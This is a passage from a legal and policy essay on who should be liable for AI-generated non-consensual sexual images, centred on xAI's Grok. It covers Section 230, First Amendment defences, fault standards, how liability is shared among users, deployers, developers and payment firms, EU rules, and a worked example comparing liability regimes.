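xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, publicly blames the people who ask for these images, wants them prosecuted, and has sued some of them. In Minnesota, it has called Grok's pictures its users' creations while also invoking the First Amendment. If it relies on Section 230 in California, it will have to argue that the pictures come from someone else, which would make it hard to claim that they are its own expression.

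A company that only hosts other people's posts can consistently claim that Section 230 shields it from liability for the posts and that its ranking of them is its own protected expression. A newspaper similarly expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, although it did not write them. Meta has made both claims, invoking Section 230 over the scam advertisements and arguing elsewhere that its ranking is protected. In 2024 the Third Circuit took a different view and let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not cover them.

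With a generated picture, the company isn't selecting somebody else's finished post. If xAI says that a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman is its own message, it admits to being at least partly responsible for creating the picture, which is all the statute requires. It can't also claim that the picture came entirely from somebody else.

xAI does have a consistent position available. It can say that users create the pictures and that it is defending their free-speech rights, not its own. That is why Minnesota's objection to xAI speaking for its users matters so much. Claiming only its rules about what Grok refuses to draw as its own expression would also be consistent, but a woman who sues over a nude is complaining about a picture that Grok did make.

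A company that loses the Section 230 argument does not automatically gain a free-speech right. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* suggests that content a platform adds should count as the platform's expression if Section 230 does not cover it, but notes that a federal judge's order of 5 August 2026, on California's law against addictive feeds, casts doubt on this. Section 230 depends on who is responsible for creating information, while free-speech rights depend on someone using it to express something. If Peter Salib is right that nobody speaks through a model's answers, a company could count as the creator of a nude image and still have no speech right in it.

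xAI can switch between these positions from case to case, because American courts let parties plead alternatives and usually hold a party to an earlier position only after it has won with it. Even if a court accepted that Grok's pictures were xAI's own speech, the First Amendment would be a poor substitute for Section 230. In *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect it to protect online services less broadly than the statute does. The First Amendment would probably protect xAI very little against the colleague.

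## Dividing liability among users, deployers and developers

Even if a company cannot use Section 230 or the First Amendment as a defense, the colleague still has to show that it was at fault to the degree the law requires. If she does, a court has to decide how much of her loss the company should bear when the man who asked for the picture is plainly more to blame.

### How much fault the law requires

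Lawyers usually distinguish five degrees of fault, from the most blameworthy down:

- Intent: someone wants the result, as the man wants a nude of his colleague.
- Knowledge: he is practically certain of the result, whether or not he wants it. A company has knowledge if its staff read a complaint about an account that undresses coworkers and leave the account open.
- Recklessness: he sees a substantial risk and goes ahead. A company is reckless if its own tests show that the service undresses real people and it launches anyway.
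- Negligence: he overlooks a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed, as a company does if it never runs such tests.
- Strict liability: he pays even if he took every sensible precaution.

Speech law usually rules out strict liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the city's ordinance did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court accepted that a state may make food sellers "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but it did not allow the same for booksellers. It reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for any obscene book on his shelves would stock only books he had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books too.

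Colorado convicted Billy Counterman of sending a singer hundreds of Facebook messages that frightened her, because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show at least recklessness, meaning that he was aware others could take the messages as threats and sent them anyway. The minimum is sometimes lower in civil cases. A private person who sues for defamation usually needs to prove only negligence, but the Court has ruled out defamation liability without any fault.

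Product law can impose liability without fault, so a firm that sells a pressure cooker with a faulty valve is liable however carefully it ran the factory. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a defective product. Two people had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the judges rejected their claim because it was about the ideas in the book. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products.

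Whether the imagery counts as speech or conduct affects how much the colleague has to prove. No court has settled these rules for image generators, and the entries below extend rules from related areas of law.

| Party | Minimum fault if the claim is about the image as speech | Minimum fault if the claim is about supplying the tool as conduct |
|---|---|---|
| User | For a crime, probably recklessness about consent; for damages, probably negligence | Does not apply, because he supplies no tool |
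| Deployer | For a crime, some awareness of what the service makes; for damages, probably negligence | None, if the legislature chooses strict liability |
| Developer | The same as for a deployer, but harder to prove if it never sees the requests | None, if the legislature chooses; without a statute, usually negligence or a defective design |
| Hosts, advertisers, payment firms | Probably knowledge of what the customer offers | None, if the legislature chooses; without a statute, usually knowing and substantial help |

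The classification hardly matters for the man, because he meets any of these standards. He chose a colleague he knows, and he knows he didn't ask her. It matters most for the deployer, whose knowledge is much vaguer.

Copyright law weakens the case for requiring fault. Someone who innocently publishes a copied photograph still infringes copyright, and courts have not found that this violates the First Amendment. A state could argue that using a woman's body without consent should be treated at least as strictly as using a photographer's work. But fair use protects critics and parodists in copyright cases, and Minnesota's law has no comparable exception.

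It is also uncertain how well the reasoning in *Smith* fits an image service. A deployer can run an automatic check on every picture, whereas a bookseller can't read every book. But the check makes mistakes, and a company that is liable for every illegal picture it lets through but not for lawful ones it blocks will set the check to refuse anything doubtful. The worry about lost lawful speech therefore still applies, though less strongly.

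### Who deserves the blame?

Arguments about who should pay are based mostly on intent, control, knowledge, the cost of prevention, profit and ability to pay. These considerations often point to different defendants.

Intent is the strongest ground for blame, and usually only the user intends the harm. But one person's intent to cause harm does not excuse another's carelessness about that risk. A hotel that leaves a guest's door lock broken can be liable when an intruder attacks her, even though the intruder is much more to blame.

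The deployer of a hosted service has the most control. It receives every request, can refuse it, and can keep records that identify the user. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), a Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images of her from her photographs. She says xAI sent the national reporting centre only the original photograph, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have helped them find him. If this is true, xAI could have stopped the images, and it also had the evidence police needed to hold him accountable.

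Making a company liable only for the specific images it knows about gives it a reason not to look for them. A standard based on general knowledge of the risk avoids this problem, because since January 2026 no company that offers image editing can plausibly claim to be unaware of nudification. A court can then ask what the company did about the risk.

The cost of prevention has the clearest rationale as a basis for dividing liability. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss from an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Courts often use a related test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. Under this test, a person is negligent if a precaution they omitted would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, weighted by the likelihood of that harm. Competitors' practices are useful evidence of what prevention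 costs. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reported that a complaint against xAI makes this comparison, alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta largely block requests for sexual images.

Profit alone is a weak reason to hold a firm liable, since electricity companies also earn money from people who run nudification services. It matters more when a firm earns money from the abuse itself. The same complaint alleges that xAI first responded to the scandal by restricting image generation to paying subscribers instead of disabling it. This suggests that xAI valued the income, but the restriction might have been partly a safety measure, because payment details make users easier to trace.

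A party's ability to pay is not evidence that it did wrong. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok and other matters, but that would be a poor reason to find it liable. Ability to pay becomes relevant once a court has found several parties responsible and one of them cannot pay its share.

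### The user, and xAI's attempts to make him pay

Victims often cannot find the user, and if they do, he may have no money. xAI has nonetheless presented users as the right people to sue. On 14 July 2026 it filed a claim in Texas against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that this was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own system produced. xAI alleges that Harwood breached its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and it wants damages and a permanent court order against him. Meanwhile, a claim in London's High Court tests whether xAI, as developer, is liable for what its users make.

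The terms also contain an indemnity clause requiring the user to cover losses that his conduct causes the company. Techdirt reported that xAI wants Harwood to pay for the lawsuits his victims bring against it. Between the two, this has some logic, because a man who deliberately makes such images is more to blame than a company that failed to stop him. Techdirt objects that xAI is suing someone for using its tool in a way the company had enabled, after Musk had publicly enjoyed a bikini picture of himself. That is a good reason not to let xAI recover everything, but Harwood could still fairly owe a share.

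The victims never agreed to the indemnity clause, so they can still sue xAI. The company can then try to recover any damages from the user, who may not have the money. American courts also interpret such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own misconduct.

Minnesota's legislature chose to regulate the service instead of relying on claims against users. Judge Frank called that choice "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" in a September order (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). The US Justice Department had supported xAI in the case.

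### Services that exist to undress people

A company whose only service is nudifying photos is nearly as blameworthy as its users, because it intends them to make these images, controls the tool and earns its money from the result. Its advertising often proves the intent. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, told Minnesota's legislature that such services advertise on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want".

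Copyright law offers a useful model. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' music piracy just because it knew about the piracy and kept them connected. The provider must have intended the infringement, as shown by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it. Under that test, a dedicated nudification service would be liable, while a general image editor usually would not.

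Tennessee has taken a similar approach in its criminal law, which punishes people who knowingly make, distribute or possess tools designed to create the material it bans. Arkansas instead lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of image technology that somebody has used to make a deepfake, if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, point out that a nudification tool that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but perhaps not Arkansas's. The difference matters more for a general service that people misuse thousands of times a day. A design test may miss that service because nobody designed it for nudification, so a state probably needs both tests.

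Even a well-drafted law has limited effect on an anonymous operator abroad. Strict liability adds little in that case because the difficulty is finding the company and its assets, not proving its fault.

### General-purpose services

Most of what people make with a general image service is lawful, so its owner may sincerely not want people to make nudified pictures with it. In that case, the owner's liability depends mainly on how hard it tried to prevent them.

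The most detailed analysis of that question concerns German criminal law. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assessed scenarios in which someone generates realistic sexual images of children, then resolved their disagreements. German law punishes only individuals, so when the provider is a company, its legal representative is at risk of criminal liability, not its engineers.

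In one analysis of German law, the user is the perpetrator. The person responsible for the model may be an accomplice for aiding the user, but only if they acted with intent, because German law does not punish negligence in this area. Intent includes foreseeing that users may create harmful images and accepting it. This is close to recklessness in American law, except that the German standard requires accepting the outcome, not only taking the risk.

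Several facts help to show whether he accepted it:

- State-of-the-art moderation can reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, so he is unlikely to be an accomplice. If moderation is absent or outdated, prosecutors can argue that he knowingly accepted the risk.
- For a hosted service, the safeguards must be up to date each time a user makes a request, because the provider can still improve them.
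- Terms of use that forbid such images do not protect him. They can even help to prove that he foresaw the problem.
- Storing illegal images is not automatically a crime, but he must act without delay once he knows about them. If he knowingly sells them as part of users' histories, he may become a main offender himself.

If a company's terms of use ban harmful imagery but the company does not enforce the ban, that suggests it foresaw the problem and did little about it. But a company that closes accounts and reports users has evidence that it did not accept the misuse. If a ban counted against a company regardless of enforcement, companies would be penalized for giving honest warnings.

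No court has tested the analysis, and it covers only images of children, so it does not decide the colleague's case. But it shows that a legal system can hold providers responsible without strict liability and regardless of whether they saw a particular picture. It also shows a drawback of relying on criminal law, which requires that somebody acted with intent. A careless company whose director never thought about the problem commits no crime, though civil negligence would cover him.

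A company may also supply the model behind other companies' apps. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represents the Tennessee teenagers, alleges that xAI licenses Grok to third-party apps and makes abuse images for their customers on its own servers. If so, xAI is a developer in relation to those apps but keeps much of a deployer's control, because every request passes through its servers. It could refuse requests for abuse images and cut off an app that sends too many.

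### Developers of downloadable models

A developer that releases a model for anyone to download loses nearly all of that control. It doesn't learn about the man's request, can't refuse it and can't recall the copy on his laptop. It has to act before release to prevent harm, for example by removing abuse images from the training data. This filtering helps, but Ding and colleagues note that models can still produce such images afterward.

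Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to downloaded models. The developer needs to have state-of-the-art safeguards in place when the user downloads the model, but isn't held to later improvements in the field. If a third party has modified the model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 modified models on developer platforms that are intended for deepfakes, most of them sexual. The people who made these models chose a purpose that the original developer had left open.

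This division is reasonable, but it can reward a company for giving up control. The owner of a hosted service has to keep improving its safeguards, while a developer who publishes the model has to meet the standard only at the time of each download. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that providers host their models for safety, and a law that made hosting legally riskier would discourage this. A developer's liability should therefore depend on whether releasing the model was itself careless, given what the developer's tests showed and how easily others could adapt it.

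Strict liability would be hard to justify here. A hosted service can add expected damages to its subscription price, but developers who give models away have no price to raise. Many of them are academics or small firms, and the threat of unlimited damages would probably stop them from publishing models with mostly lawful uses. Negligence is the better standard, and it would allow the claim that Stability AI trained models on abuse images to go ahead if the plaintiffs can prove it.

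### Hosts, advertisers and payment firms

Ding and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred sources and identified 11 kinds of technology that support non-consensual intimate images, in five roles: creation, distribution, discovery, infrastructure and payment. They also read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly target technology actors. Most of the laws punish individuals who make, request or share the images.

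The businesses that support nudification services are often easier to reach than the services themselves. An audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of 85 nudification sites, and that Google's sign-in worked on 53. A report on app stores found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph, with more than 705 million downloads between them. That figure counts all downloads of these apps, not the number of people who used them to nudify someone. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

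Decisions by service providers, app stores and model-sharing platforms can have large effects. In May 2025 the largest deepfake pornography site, with more than 650,000 users, closed after an unnamed service provider cut it off. In April 2026 NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store over sexualised deepfakes. But restrictions can also move the activity elsewhere. When a model-sharing platform banned models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another platform.

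A host is still less blameworthy than the service it hosts. Cloudflare supplies a nudification site with the same services as its other customers, and it neither makes the pictures nor wants them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for aiding an Islamic State attack merely because they knew that the group used their platforms. By analogy, a payment firm would have to do more to be liable than process cards for thousands of merchants, one of which turns out to sell nudification.

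In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to refuse sellers of deepfake tools once they knew about them, and to look for such sellers themselves. Failing to act on specific notice is a good basis for liability, because refusing a known seller costs little and the firm knows whom it is serving. A general duty to search would cost far more, and firms would probably drop any customer whose business involved sex. Advertisers and app stores can check more easily than payment firms, since many of them review what they accept, so it is fair to expect more of them.

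### What the European Union has adopted

In 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. As the European Parliament described the agreement in May, companies may not market a system made for this purpose or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent such images, and deployers may not use a system to make them. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine for prohibited practices under the Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

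The European rule resembles Tennessee's approach for dedicated services and Arkansas's for general ones. Unlike Minnesota's, it takes consent into account and lets a careful company comply even if an occasional illegal picture gets through. Its weakness is the word "reasonable", which regulators will have to interpret for technology that changes every few months.

In the Act, "deployer" means someone who uses a system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban does not apply to the man in the office, and national criminal laws have to cover him. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and sharing them publicly without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

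The AI Act does not give the colleague damages. The EU's new product liability rules might, because they treat software as a product, but they apply only to products marketed from 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not fault. Damage includes medically recognised psychological injury, which could cover a woman with post-traumatic stress but not one who is only humiliated. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the company's liability. A court could still decide that abuse alone does not make a tool defective, so the victim would probably have to show that the safeguards were worse than people are entitled to expect.

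### An invented example

Suppose that users of a general-purpose service make 2,000 illegal images a month and that each causes $5,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the images costs $300,000 a month and prevents $9.5 million of harm. The remaining 100 images cause $500,000 of harm.

A company without the filter is clearly negligent under Hand's test. The table shows what the company would pay each month under different rules if every image led to a claim. The last row uses Minnesota's maximum penalty of $500,000 per image and excludes the victims' own claims.

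| Rule | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $300,000 |
| Negligence | $10 million | $300,000 |
| Strict liability for actual harm | $10 million | $800,000 |
| Maximum penalty for every image | $1 billion | $50.3 million |

Every rule except no liability gives the company a good reason to install the filter, but the rules differ in who bears the loss from the last 100 images and how much the company owes. Under negligence, the victims bear the loss because the company took the sensible precaution. Under strict liability for actual harm, the company bears it. With maximum penalties, the company would owe $50 million, 100 times the $500,000 in harm.

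Suppose also that the feature earns $4 million a month from lawful pictures. A company that pays for actual harm still makes $3.2 million and keeps the feature. A company that expects maximum penalties would lose more than $46 million, so it would withdraw the feature or block every picture showing bare skin. Swimwear shops, medical illustrators and political satirists would lose a useful tool, and the public would avoid at most $500,000 of harm. This over-deterrence is the economic version of the worry about booksellers in *Smith*.

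One strong argument for penalties well above the harm is that most images never lead to a case. If only one in 100 does, a $500,000 penalty averages $5,000 per image, which equals the harm each one causes. Lower penalties would then let the company keep offering nudification and treat the penalties as a minor business expense. But the argument depends on violations staying hidden. A hosted service keeps records, and an attorney general who obtains them could count every illegal image at once. Minnesota's figure is also a maximum, but a company deciding whether to keep a feature can't count on a court imposing less.

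The average harm of $5,000 per image is the least certain assumption. A woman who misses two months of work and goes into debt suffers far more harm than that, while another may never learn that the picture exists. If the average were $50,000, the 100 remaining images would cause $5 million of harm, and the maximum penalties would still be ten times too high.

Victims have a good reply to complaints about over-deterrence. Without strict liability, the women in the last 100 images must recover from the users. Many will never find out who the user was, and others will win judgments against users with no money. A company with a million subscribers could pay the $500,000 by charging each subscriber 50 cents more a month. Since the people who enjoy the service also create its risks, it seems fairer to spread the loss among them than to leave it with 100 women who may never have used it. But this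 argument supports making the company pay $5,000 for each image, not $500,000.

### Joint liability, proportionate shares or a safe harbour

Suppose the colleague wins $100,000, and a jury finds the man, who has no money, 70 per cent responsible, the deployer 25 per cent and the developer 5 per cent.

Under joint liability, she can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. If the two companies split the man's share in proportion to their own, the deployer pays about $83,000 and the developer about $17,000. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so she gets $30,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

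The usual objection to joint liability is that it punishes defendants for being wealthy. In a 1987 Florida case, a jury found Walt Disney World 1 per cent at fault for a crash on one of its rides, but Disney had to pay 86 per cent of the damages because the injured woman could not collect from the other driver, who was her husband. Many states have since limited joint liability. The objection is serious for the developer in the example, who could owe the entire $100,000 if the deployer also went bankrupt.

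It is much weaker against the deployer, which is supposed to guard against users like this man. A jury will nearly always find such a man mostly to blame, so under proportionate shares the deployer would pay very little for failing to stop him. The same is true of the hotel with the broken lock. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many courts follow, therefore recommends that someone who fails to protect a person from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. That rule suits a deployer that knew about nudification and did little. A developer with no control over the service should normally owe only its own share.

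A safe harbour would protect a company from liability if it had reasonable safeguards. This gives a small firm certainty and avoids the $50 million problem, but the quality of the safeguards then depends on whoever defines "reasonable". In the invented example, suppose a better filter would cut the remaining images from 100 to 20 for an extra $100,000 a month. It would avert another $400,000 of harm, but a company already in the safe harbour would save nothing by buying it. If the company had to pay for actual harm, it would buy the filter.

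A legislature could treat penalties and compensation separately. A company with up-to-date safeguards, independent tests and records that help police identify users would be exempt from penalties. It would still have to compensate victims for their actual losses, but could try to recover the money from the users. A company without these measures would face both penalties and compensation claims. Companies would still have a reason to improve, women who can't find the user would be compensated, and the threat of penalties would no longer lead companies that take these measures to block lawful images.

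The plan works only if courts treat supplying the tool as conduct. If they treat the claim as one about speech, they will probably require at least negligence before holding a company liable, and a company with a good filter has not been negligent. The women in the last 100 images could then seek compensation only from users they may never find, unless the state paid them from a fund. The state could finance the fund with a small levy on image services, though a tax aimed at businesses that help people make pictures would raise its own First Amendment question.
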